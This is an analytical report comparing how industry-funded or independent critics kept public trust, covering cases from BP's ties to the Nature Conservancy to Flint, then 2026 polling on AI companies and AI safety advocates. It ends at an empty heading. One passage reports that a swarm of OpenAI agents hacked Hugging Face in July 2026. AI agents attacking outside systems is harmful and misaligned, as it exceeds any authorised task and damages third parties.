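Its tax filings cover a longer period. The 2009 and 2010 figures come from Siviq's *The Nature Conservancy*, a page of filing data, and the later totals come from ProPublica's *Nature Conservancy*.

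| Year to June | Total contributions and grants |
|---|---|
| 2009 | $637 million |
| 2010 | $649 million |
| 2011 | $653 million |
| 2012 | $686 million |
| 2013 | $611 million |

The total rose slightly in the year after the spill, but it includes government grants, which don't depend on what donors think of BP. "All other contributions", which excludes those grants, fell 4%, from $522 million to $500 million, as Siviq also shows. The drop of about $21 million was more than twice what BP had given altogether.

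BP's money was a bad bargain for the charity if the BP connection caused the whole drop, but the connection may have caused none of it. Contributions to a charity of this size vary a great deal with a few large gifts, and the total fell by $75 million in 2013, long after the spill. The year to June 2010 isn't a clean baseline either, because it included the first ten weeks of the spill.

Polling on the Conservancy is unusually good for a campaigning body, though no poll asked the same question just before and just after the spill. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nature Conservancy Rates Highest of Trusted Groups* (2006), 79% of people who knew the charity trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, a higher share than for any of the other 12 groups in the poll. The Conservancy had just been through a two-year Senate investigation into its land sales and other practices, and had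 changed many of them as a result.

After the spill, the polling firm Harris asked Americans about charities by name. Harris Interactive's *Non-profit Sector Shows Improvement in Brand Equity Despite Several High-Profile Missteps* (2011) names two organisations that lost ground after bad publicity, the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen and National Public Radio, and doesn't mention the Conservancy. A year later, Harris Poll (2012) placed the Conservancy above the average for environmental charities, although environmental charities had the lowest average of any type.

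Harris's main score combines familiarity, perceived quality and willingness to donate, so it doesn't measure trust, but it can reflect a scandal. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reports that Komen dropped from 2nd to 56th of 79 charities in a survey that began on 31 January 2012, the week news broke that Komen was cutting off grants to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. Komen had made that decision itself, whereas the Conservancy had only been linked to others with bad reputations. The comparison suggests that people forgive such links more readily than an organization's own decisions.

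Many of the complaints were about the Conservancy's own behaviour. Its chief executive, Mark Tercek, first responded to the spill with a statement that didn't mention BP and urged against "ranting". A birdwatcher who admired the charity's fieldwork wondered whether its leaders were "pulling their punches". Dean Zerbe, a lawyer who had investigated the Conservancy for the Senate, thought its relationship with BP had done less harm than its gentle treatment of the company in the first weeks, according to Animal People's *BP partnered with The Nature Conservancy & other big green groups* (2010).

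The Conservancy is an imperfect example of a critic because it had always avoided confronting companies. Its members had joined a charity that worked with industry, even if they didn't know which firms. A group that raised money by fighting oil companies would probably have lost more.

### The American Pain Foundation

The American Pain Foundation described itself as the largest US organisation for people in pain. It campaigned for better treatment while prescriptions of opioids, which are strong and addictive painkillers, were contributing to an epidemic of fatal overdoses.

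ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in December 2011 that makers of drugs and medical devices had provided 90% of the foundation's $5 million in funding in 2010, and that its guides for patients, journalists and policymakers had played down the risks of opioids and exaggerated the benefits. The Senate Finance Committee later cited a guide, paid for by three drug companies and available on the foundation's website, which said that opioids on their own had no maximum dose.

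On 8 May 2012 Senator Max Baucus, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, and Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the foundation and several drug companies to ask about their finances. In their letter to the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, they raised the concern that companies were using "supposedly independent" medical organisations for marketing and to influence regulation. The foundation announced that evening that it would cease to exist immediately.

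RAPS (2012) reports that the board had already voted on 3 May to dissolve the foundation because it could not cover its costs, although the timing makes the inquiry look like the cause. The December investigation may have scared off donors, or the drug companies may have cut their giving for their own reasons. We can't tell without the foundation's accounts for those months. No one polled patients on whether they still trusted the foundation.

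Senators and journalists clearly stopped trusting the foundation, and they had good reason. They blamed it for its own conduct, because it had given patients misleading advice about a dangerous product, and that advice favoured the companies that paid for it. The foundation was hardly a critic of the industry. Its case shows what may happen to a body that reassures members who expect it to warn them.

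Some people regretted the Pain Foundation's closure. *Pain Foundation's Drug Money Was A Shame, But So Is Group's Demise* (Foreman, 2012) describes the group as compromised by drug money, but also as an advocate that patients with chronic pain had lost.

### GambleAware

GambleAware was a British charity that paid for research, education and treatment for gambling harm. According to the trade publication SBC News (2026), it was the main commissioner of this work for more than two decades, using voluntary contributions from gambling companies.

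Everyone in the field knew where GambleAware's money came from, and the charity published details of the donations. Its opponents argued that a charity whose donors could stop paying at any time could not say all it should about them. In 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) in England stopped taking GambleAware's money for its gambling clinics, partly because patients were uneasy about treatment that the industry had paid for.

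In April 2025 the government replaced voluntary donations with a statutory levy. Most licensed firms pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings (Vixio, *GambleAware’s Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment*, 2025).

The government chose three public bodies instead of GambleAware to spend the money: the NHS for treatment, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities for prevention, and UK Research and Innovation for research (*Anna Hargrave*, an article by the charity's chief executive). In July 2025 GambleAware announced that it would close (Civil Society, *Gambling charity to close following introduction of new anti-gambling legislation*, 2025), and it stopped operating on 31 March 2026.

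The government may have wanted a public system whatever it thought of GambleAware, so the charity's closure may not be a punishment for taking gambling money. GambleAware describes the closure as planned, and wrote in the Big Issue that no charity, however effective, could replace a statutory system. An organisation about to close has reasons to say this, but the argument is sound because a public health service shouldn't depend on annual donations.

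The strongest sign of lost trust in this case is therefore the NHS's refusal of industry money in 2022. The refusal came from patients and health officials, who had to decide whether to rely on services the industry paid for. It is unknown whether the wider public trusted GambleAware less than other charities.

The levy also prevents companies from withdrawing money when they dislike a piece of research, as they could with donations. However, Vixio reports fears that research will become politicised now that government bodies decide what to fund.

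### Three people who warned about finance

Brooksley Born, Raghuram Rajan and Elizabeth Warren all warned about finance before 2008, and none of them depended on banks for a living.

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets. She was a regulator rather than a critic in the strict sense, but she warned about contracts that her agency did not control. In 1998 the agency asked for comments on whether to regulate derivatives that firms traded privately with each other. The chairman of the Federal Reserve, the Treasury secretary and the head of the SEC publicly objected, and Congress temporarily barred the agency from acting. Born left in 1999, and a law passed in 2000 exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

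In 2008 such contracts brought the insurer AIG close to collapse. Arthur Levitt, who had opposed Born when he headed the SEC, later said he had been wrong. In 2009 Born received the John F. Kennedy Profile in Courage Award and joined the official commission on the causes of the financial crisis.

In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that financiers' pay encouraged them to take risks that would rarely go wrong but would be disastrous when they did. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the basic premise misguided. Rajan had co-written a book defending free financial markets, so his critics could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of finance. After the 2008 crash his paper became one of the best-known warnings in economics, and in 2013 he became governor of India's central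 bank.

Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard law professor, had spent years studying why families go bankrupt. In 2007 she proposed a federal agency to protect borrowers, comparing dangerous mortgages to toasters that catch fire. Congress chose her in 2008 to help oversee the bank bailout. In 2010 it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Senate Republicans opposed her as its director, so President Obama nominated someone else. She won a Senate seat in Massachusetts in 2012.

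Born, Rajan and Warren all gained standing after the crash, but mostly among people who follow finance professionally. Born's award and Rajan's appointment are evidence of what committees and governments thought of them, but most Americans have probably never heard of either. Warren faced voters, but voters judge a candidate's party and opponent as well as her record. After she became a Democratic politician, opinions of her divided largely by party, and polls could no longer separate trust in her as a critic from support for her as a senator.

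Public support for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Elizabeth Warren proposed, has been easier to poll than trust in Warren herself. Surveys commissioned by Americans for Financial Reform and the Center for Responsible Lending, which both campaigned for the bureau, have repeatedly found that large majorities of voters support it, including many Republicans. The sponsors had an interest in that result, and people who hear a short description of an agency that protects consumers are likely to approve. These polls measure demand for regulation better than they measure trust in the bureau, let alone in Warren. Despite this support, the Trump administration told the bureau's staff in February 2025 to stop most of their work.

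The three critics' reputations could have risen because they were independent or because they were right. All three were both, so we can't separate the two explanations from these cases alone. We would also need to know what happened to independent critics whose warnings proved wrong, but they are hard to identify because hardly anyone remembers them.

### Marc Edwards in Flint

In 2014 Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the Flint River to save money. Officials did not add chemicals to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the water. A state-appointed manager ran the city's finances, and the state's environmental regulator insisted the water was safe, so the wrongdoers were public bodies rather than companies.

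Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, had spent years and a good deal of his own money challenging federal officials over lead in Washington, DC's water. In 2015 a Flint resident, LeeAnne Walters, asked him for help. His team and local volunteers tested hundreds of homes and found lead above 25 parts per billion in about a tenth of them. The federal rule requires action if more than a tenth of samples exceed 15. State officials first disputed the results, but in October the city went back to its old water supplier.

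Edwards probably had a better record than most critics with the people he was trying to help. In January 2016 the governor put him on a committee to coordinate the response. Later that year he reported that lead levels in the water were falling, and by 2017 both his tests and the state's showed levels below the federal limit. He still advised people to use filters.

Some of the residents and activists who had worked with Edwards later attacked him. He had publicly criticised other people's claims about the water, including those of a group testing it independently. In 2018 dozens of people signed an open letter complaining about his conduct. Edwards sued three activists for defamation, and a judge dismissed the case in 2019.

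The open letter shows that a vocal group turned against him, but no poll shows how many other residents did. His good news may have been one reason, but he had also been harsh about other activists, and people had another reason to resent him after he went to court.

Still, good news could plausibly make people trust a critic less. Officials had told Flint's residents that the water was safe when it wasn't. Edwards was saying something similar when he said it was getting better, and he said it while serving on the governor's committee. Residents might have continued to trust his ability as an engineer while coming to doubt his good intentions.

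Edwards had been right twice, in Washington and in Flint, but some of the people who benefited stopped believing him. This complicates what students in Plymouth said after the BSE crisis, that they cared most about whether a source had been right before.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets out four things that might explain what happened to each critic. Several of the entries are judgements.

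| Critic | Industry money | Tie public before the scandal | Costly opposition | Later vouched for the industry | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature Conservancy | A small share of income from BP | Yes, but not well known | Little | Defended joint projects with BP | Complaints, few cancellations |
| American Pain Foundation | 90% in 2010 | Not widely known until 2011 | None | Yes, throughout | Senate inquiry, closure |
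| GambleAware | Voluntary donations | Yes, and well known | Little | No | NHS refused its money, others took over its work |
| Born | None | No tie | Yes | No | Lost the fight, later honoured |
| Rajan | None | No tie | Some | No | Dismissed, later honoured |
| Warren | None | No tie | Yes | No | Bureau created, elected senator |
| Edwards | None, but later sat on the governor's committee | No tie until 2016 | Yes | Said the water was improving | Some allies turned on him |

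Vouching for the wrongdoer seems to have done the most damage. The foundation and Edwards both did so and were attacked for what they had told the public, though only the foundation had taken industry money. The Conservancy had also taken money, but after the spill it said little in BP's favour beyond defending their joint projects, and most of its supporters stayed. The foundation was more to blame than Edwards, because it misled patients while he reported what his measurements showed.

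Money mattered too, most clearly for GambleAware, whose funding drew objections from patients and officials even though it was public. The amount may also matter. BP gave the Conservancy $10 million over about two decades, or roughly $500,000 a year, which is about 0.1% of the Conservancy's annual income of more than half a billion dollars. The pain foundation could not have survived without its donors. But it also behaved much worse than the Conservancy, so these two cases don't show how much of the difference was due to money.

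Disclosure seems less useful than one might hope. The Conservancy's disclosure did not reach some of its own supporters, and GambleAware's did not answer the objection to its financial dependence. Disclosure may still prevent something worse, because a charity whose secret funding is exposed has to explain both the funding and the secrecy. By contrast, the Dutch financial regulator's press release did it no measurable harm.

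Born and Warren had made sacrifices to oppose an industry, and that record helped them after events proved them right. A similar record did not protect Edwards once he changed his message, though he might have lost far more supporters without it. The table lacks anyone who took an industry's money and then attacked that industry at real personal sacrifice. Such a critic would be the best test of whether a good record can make up for a financial tie.

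### Should critics take an industry's money, or work with it?

Supporters of working with an industry argue that it gives a charity access, information and influence. A partner may see a company's plans for a gas field and get the wells moved, rather than complaining after the field is built. The Nature Conservancy worked with BP to limit the damage from drilling in Colorado and Wyoming. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Choosing Wisely* (2010) reports that the Conservancy's chief scientist, Peter Kareiva, argued that it engaged with the energy industry precisely because the industry often harms the environment. If companies are going to drill anyway, a charity that refuses to talk to them keeps its reputation but may save less land.

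In Pain News Network's *Senate Report Finds Opioid Makers Paid Millions to Non-Profits*, Lynn Webster, a past president of the American Academy of Pain Medicine, says that many patient and professional groups would not exist without industry support, because the government doesn't fund them. This is true of many small charities, but it's a weak defence of the pain foundation, because patients would have been better off with no guide than with one that understated the danger of their medicine.

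The main argument against accepting such funding is that a donor can silence a charity without asking it to keep quiet. The charity's staff know which statement would upset the donor, and they can always find a respectable reason to wait. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened. The Conservancy's first statement, for example, didn't mention BP, and its supporters couldn't know whether it was being tactful, was busy or feared losing a partner.

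Taking such donations can lose an organization more money than it brings in. If BP caused the entire 4% drop in the Conservancy's other contributions, the $21 million loss would equal about 43 years of BP's average donations, so accepting them would pay only if such a scandal came less than once in 43 years. If BP caused a tenth of the drop, the figure is about four years. These estimates leave out the value of the access, which may have been worth more to the Conservancy than the cash.

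Critics can have access to a company without taking its money. The Environmental Defense Fund worked with BP on carbon trading but takes no contributions from companies it works with or companies its policies would affect. It refuses these gifts partly because of how they would look. It also wants to share any new methods with other companies, and a donor might expect to keep them to itself.

Despite this rule, the Washington Post listed the fund in 2010 among the environmental groups with links to BP. But the rule gave the fund a simple answer to anyone who asked whether BP had paid for its opinions. Edwards had no such payment to explain either, yet some people in Flint took his seat on the governor's committee as a sign that he had changed sides. A critic who refuses money but accepts access is likely to face the same suspicion, especially when she has good news to report.

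## Polls on AI companies, government and AI safety advocates

American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in September and October 2026, after a summer of security breaches. In the best-known breach, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. We can learn a good deal from these polls about trust in AI companies, but less about trust in government. A limited search found no comparable polls about AI safety advocates.

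### AI companies

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults a few days later, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults also tended not to think the companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves.

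Someone who worries that a company hasn't done enough may doubt its ability or its intentions. A 2023 survey asked more directly about intentions, with a question on whether people trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits". In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 1,099 American adults, scoring "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. The average was 3.19, which means that people who said no outnumbered those who said yes by 27 percentage points.

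*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain "aren't fans" of the AI giants. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys on both sides of the Atlantic in which people distrusted technology executives as well as the technology.

The summer's breaches may not have caused much of this. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Most of the pessimism therefore predated the Hugging Face attack. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a 3-point change between samples of about this size could easily be chance.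 Opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own community rose clearly, from 65% in March to 72% in September, but people blame data centres for higher electricity prices, so the rise may have nothing to do with safety.

None of these repeated questions measured trust in the companies, so trust could have fallen even though expectations of harm did not rise. It can't have started very high, though. Three years earlier, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution on AI, commissioned that poll.

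### How many people want to slow AI down?

Estimates range from just over half to about 80%, and much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* also reports figures, from a survey of 1,001 registered voters, as does the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), from a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

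| Poll | What people could choose | Cautious answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Institute/YouGov, July 2023 | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% | 8% speed up |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 rapidly |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing development would be good or bad | 55% | 13% bad |
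| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slow or stop development to understand the safety risks better | Nearly 8 in 10 | Not reported |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% | 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Reuters/Ipsos got the lowest figure, partly because about a third of its respondents were unsure or didn't answer. Among those who gave an opinion, 81% thought a slowdown would be good (55 divided by 68). Quinnipiac's question gave a reason for slowing down, which may have persuaded people who would otherwise have hesitated. Fox's figure measures a slightly different opinion from the others, because someone may want companies to be careful without wanting them to slow down.

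But many people who want AI developed safely also want the United States to stay ahead of China. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between the two, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important and 23% said staying ahead was. Quinnipiac asked about the two goals separately and found that 81% put safety before innovation and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, so at least half of the respondents must have said both. Many of them might accept a slowdown only if China slowed down too. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether.

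Support for rules is broader still. Quinnipiac found 91% thought it very or somewhat important to establish guardrails for AI. A vast majority also wanted to require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if that slowed development. Most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. These results came out around the time President Trump announced a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would arrange their own outside assessments.

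### Trust in government to manage AI

The AP-NORC poll is the best of these for comparing demand for regulation with trust in the people who would regulate. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure AI stays under human control. Yet 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and about 4 in 10 trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans on the issue. Nearly 2 in 10 trusted both parties equally, and the rest preferred one or the other.

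If 80% of adults want the government to keep AI under control and 40% trust neither party, at least 20% must hold both views, because the two groups add up to 120%. The overlap could be as large as 40%. By the same reasoning, at least 47% wanted the government to keep AI under control and disapproved of the president's performance on AI. Subtracting 40% from 80% would not measure a gap between demand and trust, because the questions differ and require different strengths of opinion.

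One interviewee, a science teacher in Utah, combined these views. She was frustrated that the president opposed regulation, but she didn't expect the Democrats to do better. She said "anyone back in Washington" was weak on helping anyone but themselves. Although she doubted politicians' intentions, she still wanted the government to protect children and privacy.

These answers only roughly measure trust in a regulator. The United States has no federal agency dedicated to regulating AI, so pollsters ask about the president and the parties instead, and party loyalty affects the answers. Even so, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

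Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 didn't want anyone to regulate it. The industry was the most common single choice, but 61% chose one of the three government options. Someone could choose the industry because she thinks only engineers understand the technology, even if she doesn't trust their motives. The poll was taken seven months before the Hugging Face attack, and the answers might be different now.

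The government can disappoint people by doing too little about AI or by being too close to the industry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Americans thought neither businesses nor the government were doing enough about AI. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* finds that 81% of voters considered it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. It also finds that voters were sceptical of the federal government's large AI contracts. People who see the government as a major customer of the industry may also doubt that it will regulate it strictly, but a question about contracts doesn't establish that.

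Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In a 2023 study by the consultancy KPMG, cited by Axios, 49% of Americans, 47% of Japanese and 45% of Britons had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 60% in Singapore, 70% in India and 86% in China. Across the 17 countries surveyed, 71% thought regulation was necessary.

### Do the same people distrust companies and government?

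In a 2023 American survey, Bullock and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in various "parts" of AI systems, including companies and governments, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). People who trusted AI companies less also tended to trust governments less. Trust in governments correlated at 0.68 with an index of trust in AI companies, so each accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. Companies averaged 3.42 and governments 3.09, both below the midpoint of 4, so the public trusted governments slightly less than the companies they might regulate.

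People were less doubtful about governments' power to regulate AI development. The average answer was 4.84, and those who said governments had this power outnumbered those who said they did not by 28 points. It seems many people thought governments could regulate AI but were not willing to rely on them to do it. When the researchers combined both questions about power with the one about trust, the correlation with trust in companies fell from 0.68 to 0.50.

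People who trust governments more tend to be less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28). According to the study's summary, people with more trust in government favour regulation, but this is true only after controlling for trust in AI companies and AI technologies.

The adjusted figures explain why. They show how many standard deviations support changes by when one kind of trust rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Trust in governments raises support for a slowdown by 0.09, trust in companies lowers it by 0.21 and trust in AI technologies lowers it by 0.38. But the others don't usually stay the same. A person whose trust in governments is one standard deviation above average is likely to be 0.68 above average on trust in companies and 0.62 above on trust in AI technologies. Adding it all up gives:

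0.09 + 0.68 × (−0.21) + 0.62 × (−0.38) ≈ −0.29

This is almost exactly the observed correlation. The small difference arises because the researchers also adjusted for age, income and other characteristics. People who distrusted governments were somewhat more likely to support slowing AI down because they usually distrusted the companies and the technology too. This fits the model described earlier, in which people who distrust both business and officials still want more control.

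With the index that includes questions about government power, the correlation between trust in government and support for regulation disappears (−0.05). Trust in government raises support by 0.23 after adjustment, but its links with trust in companies and technology cancel this out. The researchers' conclusion is still useful to a government that wants support for tough rules. Among people with the same view of the industry, those who think the government is capable of regulating it are more willing to back such rules.

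None of this shows that distrust spread from AI companies to government, because everyone answered only once, in mid-2023. The researchers say they couldn't test cause and effect. Wary people may distrust both, and the odd wording, which presents governments as part of AI systems, may have encouraged similar answers. A general dislike of AI could also explain the pattern, as in the British research on genetically modified food. When Bullock and colleagues added a measure of how dangerous people thought AI was, it became the strongest predictor of support for a slowdown, with a coefficient of 0.49, and the coefficients for trust in companies and in technology shrank by about half.

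Trust mattered less in a larger study. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI "requires regulation" was 5.28 out of 7. People with high trust in their government scored 0.12 higher than those with low trust, and people with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 higher. Neither difference is statistically significant, since each has a margin of error of about 0.16. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 higher than those who saw it as an opportunity, so fear again mattered more than trust.

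When the researchers looked only at whether people agreed at all, those who trusted technology firms had significantly higher odds of agreeing, by about 30%. Bullock and colleagues found the opposite. The two surveys covered different countries, but the differences in their questions may better explain the conflicting results. Someone who trusts AI companies can agree that AI needs some regulation, perhaps because the companies say so too, while opposing a slowdown or ban that would hurt those companies.

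Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposed AI regulations. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from government authorities or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, but only 3 points more likely if it came from a government rather than technology firms.

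The preference for government was significant in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People who trusted their government more favoured it more strongly, but even those with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government rules. People cared much more about what the rules were for than about who wrote them. Demand for AI safety rules therefore seems to exceed trust in government to make them, although polls that only ask whether companies should regulate themselves exaggerate how strongly people prefer the alternative.

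### AI safety advocates

The limited search found no poll that measured trust in AI safety advocates before and after a scandal, so there is no direct survey evidence on whether distrust of AI companies spreads to the advocates. It also found no poll on whether people trust AI safety organisations, independent scientists or departing employees as sources on AI risk, or think company leaders' warnings are sincere.

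Many people share the advocates' main concern. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten humanity's existence. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report on a Politico poll, says that 63% of Americans see AI as a serious threat to humanity. That figure includes 26% who called the threat moderate, a fifth who saw a significant risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% who thought this almost certain to happen.

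As with the FDA's critics, people can share a concern without trusting those who raise it. The Associated Press interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who mentioned the film *Terminator* when he talked about losing control of AI. He might have formed the same view even if AI safety organisations had never existed.

The polls show that many people can agree with a proposal while distrusting prominent people who make it. By September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% distrusted AI company leaders and nearly 8 in 10 wanted to slow or stop development, so at least half held both views. We can't tell whether the leaders' support made people keener on a slowdown or more suspicious of it. An employee of the AI company Anthropic resigned with a warning and insisted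 that it wasn't marketing. Interia mentions commentators who doubted him, but their views may not represent the public's.

Pollsters could easily collect better evidence if they started before the next big AI scandal. They would need to ask separately about campaign groups, university scientists, former AI company employees and current company leaders, since people might group only some of these with the industry. They should also ask about a body unrelated to AI for comparison.

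Such a poll should record whether respondents have heard of the groups they are rating. Most Americans probably can't name an AI safety organisation. If they judge an unfamiliar group by its category, as people apparently did with Japan's nuclear regulator, their ratings may depend heavily on whether the pollster describes the group as a charity, a group of scientists or an organisation founded by people from AI companies.

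## How AI safety advocates have been received

Without polls on AI safety advocates, we have to judge their reception from news reports, opinion columns and online posts. These sources show who argues against advocates and what they argue, but not how many people agree. Columnists write for readers who mostly share their politics, and people who reply to a forum post already care about its subject.

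In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His message drew over 100 million views on X in a day, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several, so the count doesn't show how many people read the message or how they received it.

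### Ties between advocates and companies

People who distrust AI companies have several reasons to group AI safety advocates with those companies, including that staff move between the two. Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and later launched Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how hundreds of millions of dollars from technology donors created a pipeline of people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government.

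Some donors also have ties to both sides. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the movement's most influential funders and invested early in Anthropic. The American Pain Foundation relied on drug makers' money, whereas here the same people funded both the company and the groups that worry about it. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might prefer groups that treat it gently, but Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose leaders are among Anthropic's harshest critics.

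Evaluators such as METR, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, can examine an unreleased model only if its developer allows it. This gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the developer even if it doesn't pay them.

The heads of AI companies voice many of the same warnings as AI safety advocates, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is an advocate himself. In 2023, he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

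A second statement, in 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* says its author invited the head of every leading US AI company to sign, and none did. The post divides the movement into people who tend to favour voluntary commitments by companies and people who want strict, legally binding standards. Company employees can be on either side. One told the post's author that he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career.

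Other advocates have no such career to protect. John Sherman had worked in television and video for decades when a 2023 article about extinction drew him into advocacy, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Some groups campaign directly against the companies. Members of Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* explains that they planned to tell a court they had acted to prevent imminent harm. Protests against Anthropic have been seen by far fewer people than have heard the warnings of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside the company's office to demand an end to the AI race.

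### The complaint about regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, has long accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring and partisan article, collects his statements. In May 2025 he said that losing control of AI and losing jobs to it were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic hyped them beyond the evidence because it had "an agenda". In October he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

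By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a proposed AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. He said Amodei and Hassabis were behind the idea. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that approving models would take so long that China would win.

The general worry has good precedents. Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, points out in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) that the US Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airlines in 40 years. Rules can protect large companies even if nobody bribes or befriends an official. If compliance cost every AI developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million.

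An exemption can remove much of this advantage. When Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025, he pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempts smaller companies. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the hypothetical small company would avoid them. It might still be covered if a regulator had to test every model before release, which is the arrangement Sacks objected to the following year.

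In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander responds to the claim that companies invented the danger to win favourable rules. If they had, he argues, researchers with nothing to gain should be less worried than company leaders. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

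This is a strong answer to the claim that companies invented the warnings, but a weaker one to the milder complaint that companies sincerely fear AI and still ask for the rules that suit them best.

Anthropic's critics disagree about which rules the company wants. Sacks says it wants heavy regulation, whereas CAIS alleges that it tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports. Both could be partly right, since a large company might want rules that it can easily meet but small competitors can't afford to. But someone who believes CAIS can hardly also believe that safety groups are lobbying for whatever Anthropic wants.

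Opponents of regulation often make that claim anyway. The Inquirer reports that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors call the advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group, disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind its critics, which Calvin denied. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, also received a subpoena.

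People can therefore suspect advocates who have no particular tie to an AI company. Advocates who criticise one company can look like agents of any of its several competitors.

### The complaint that catastrophe is advertising

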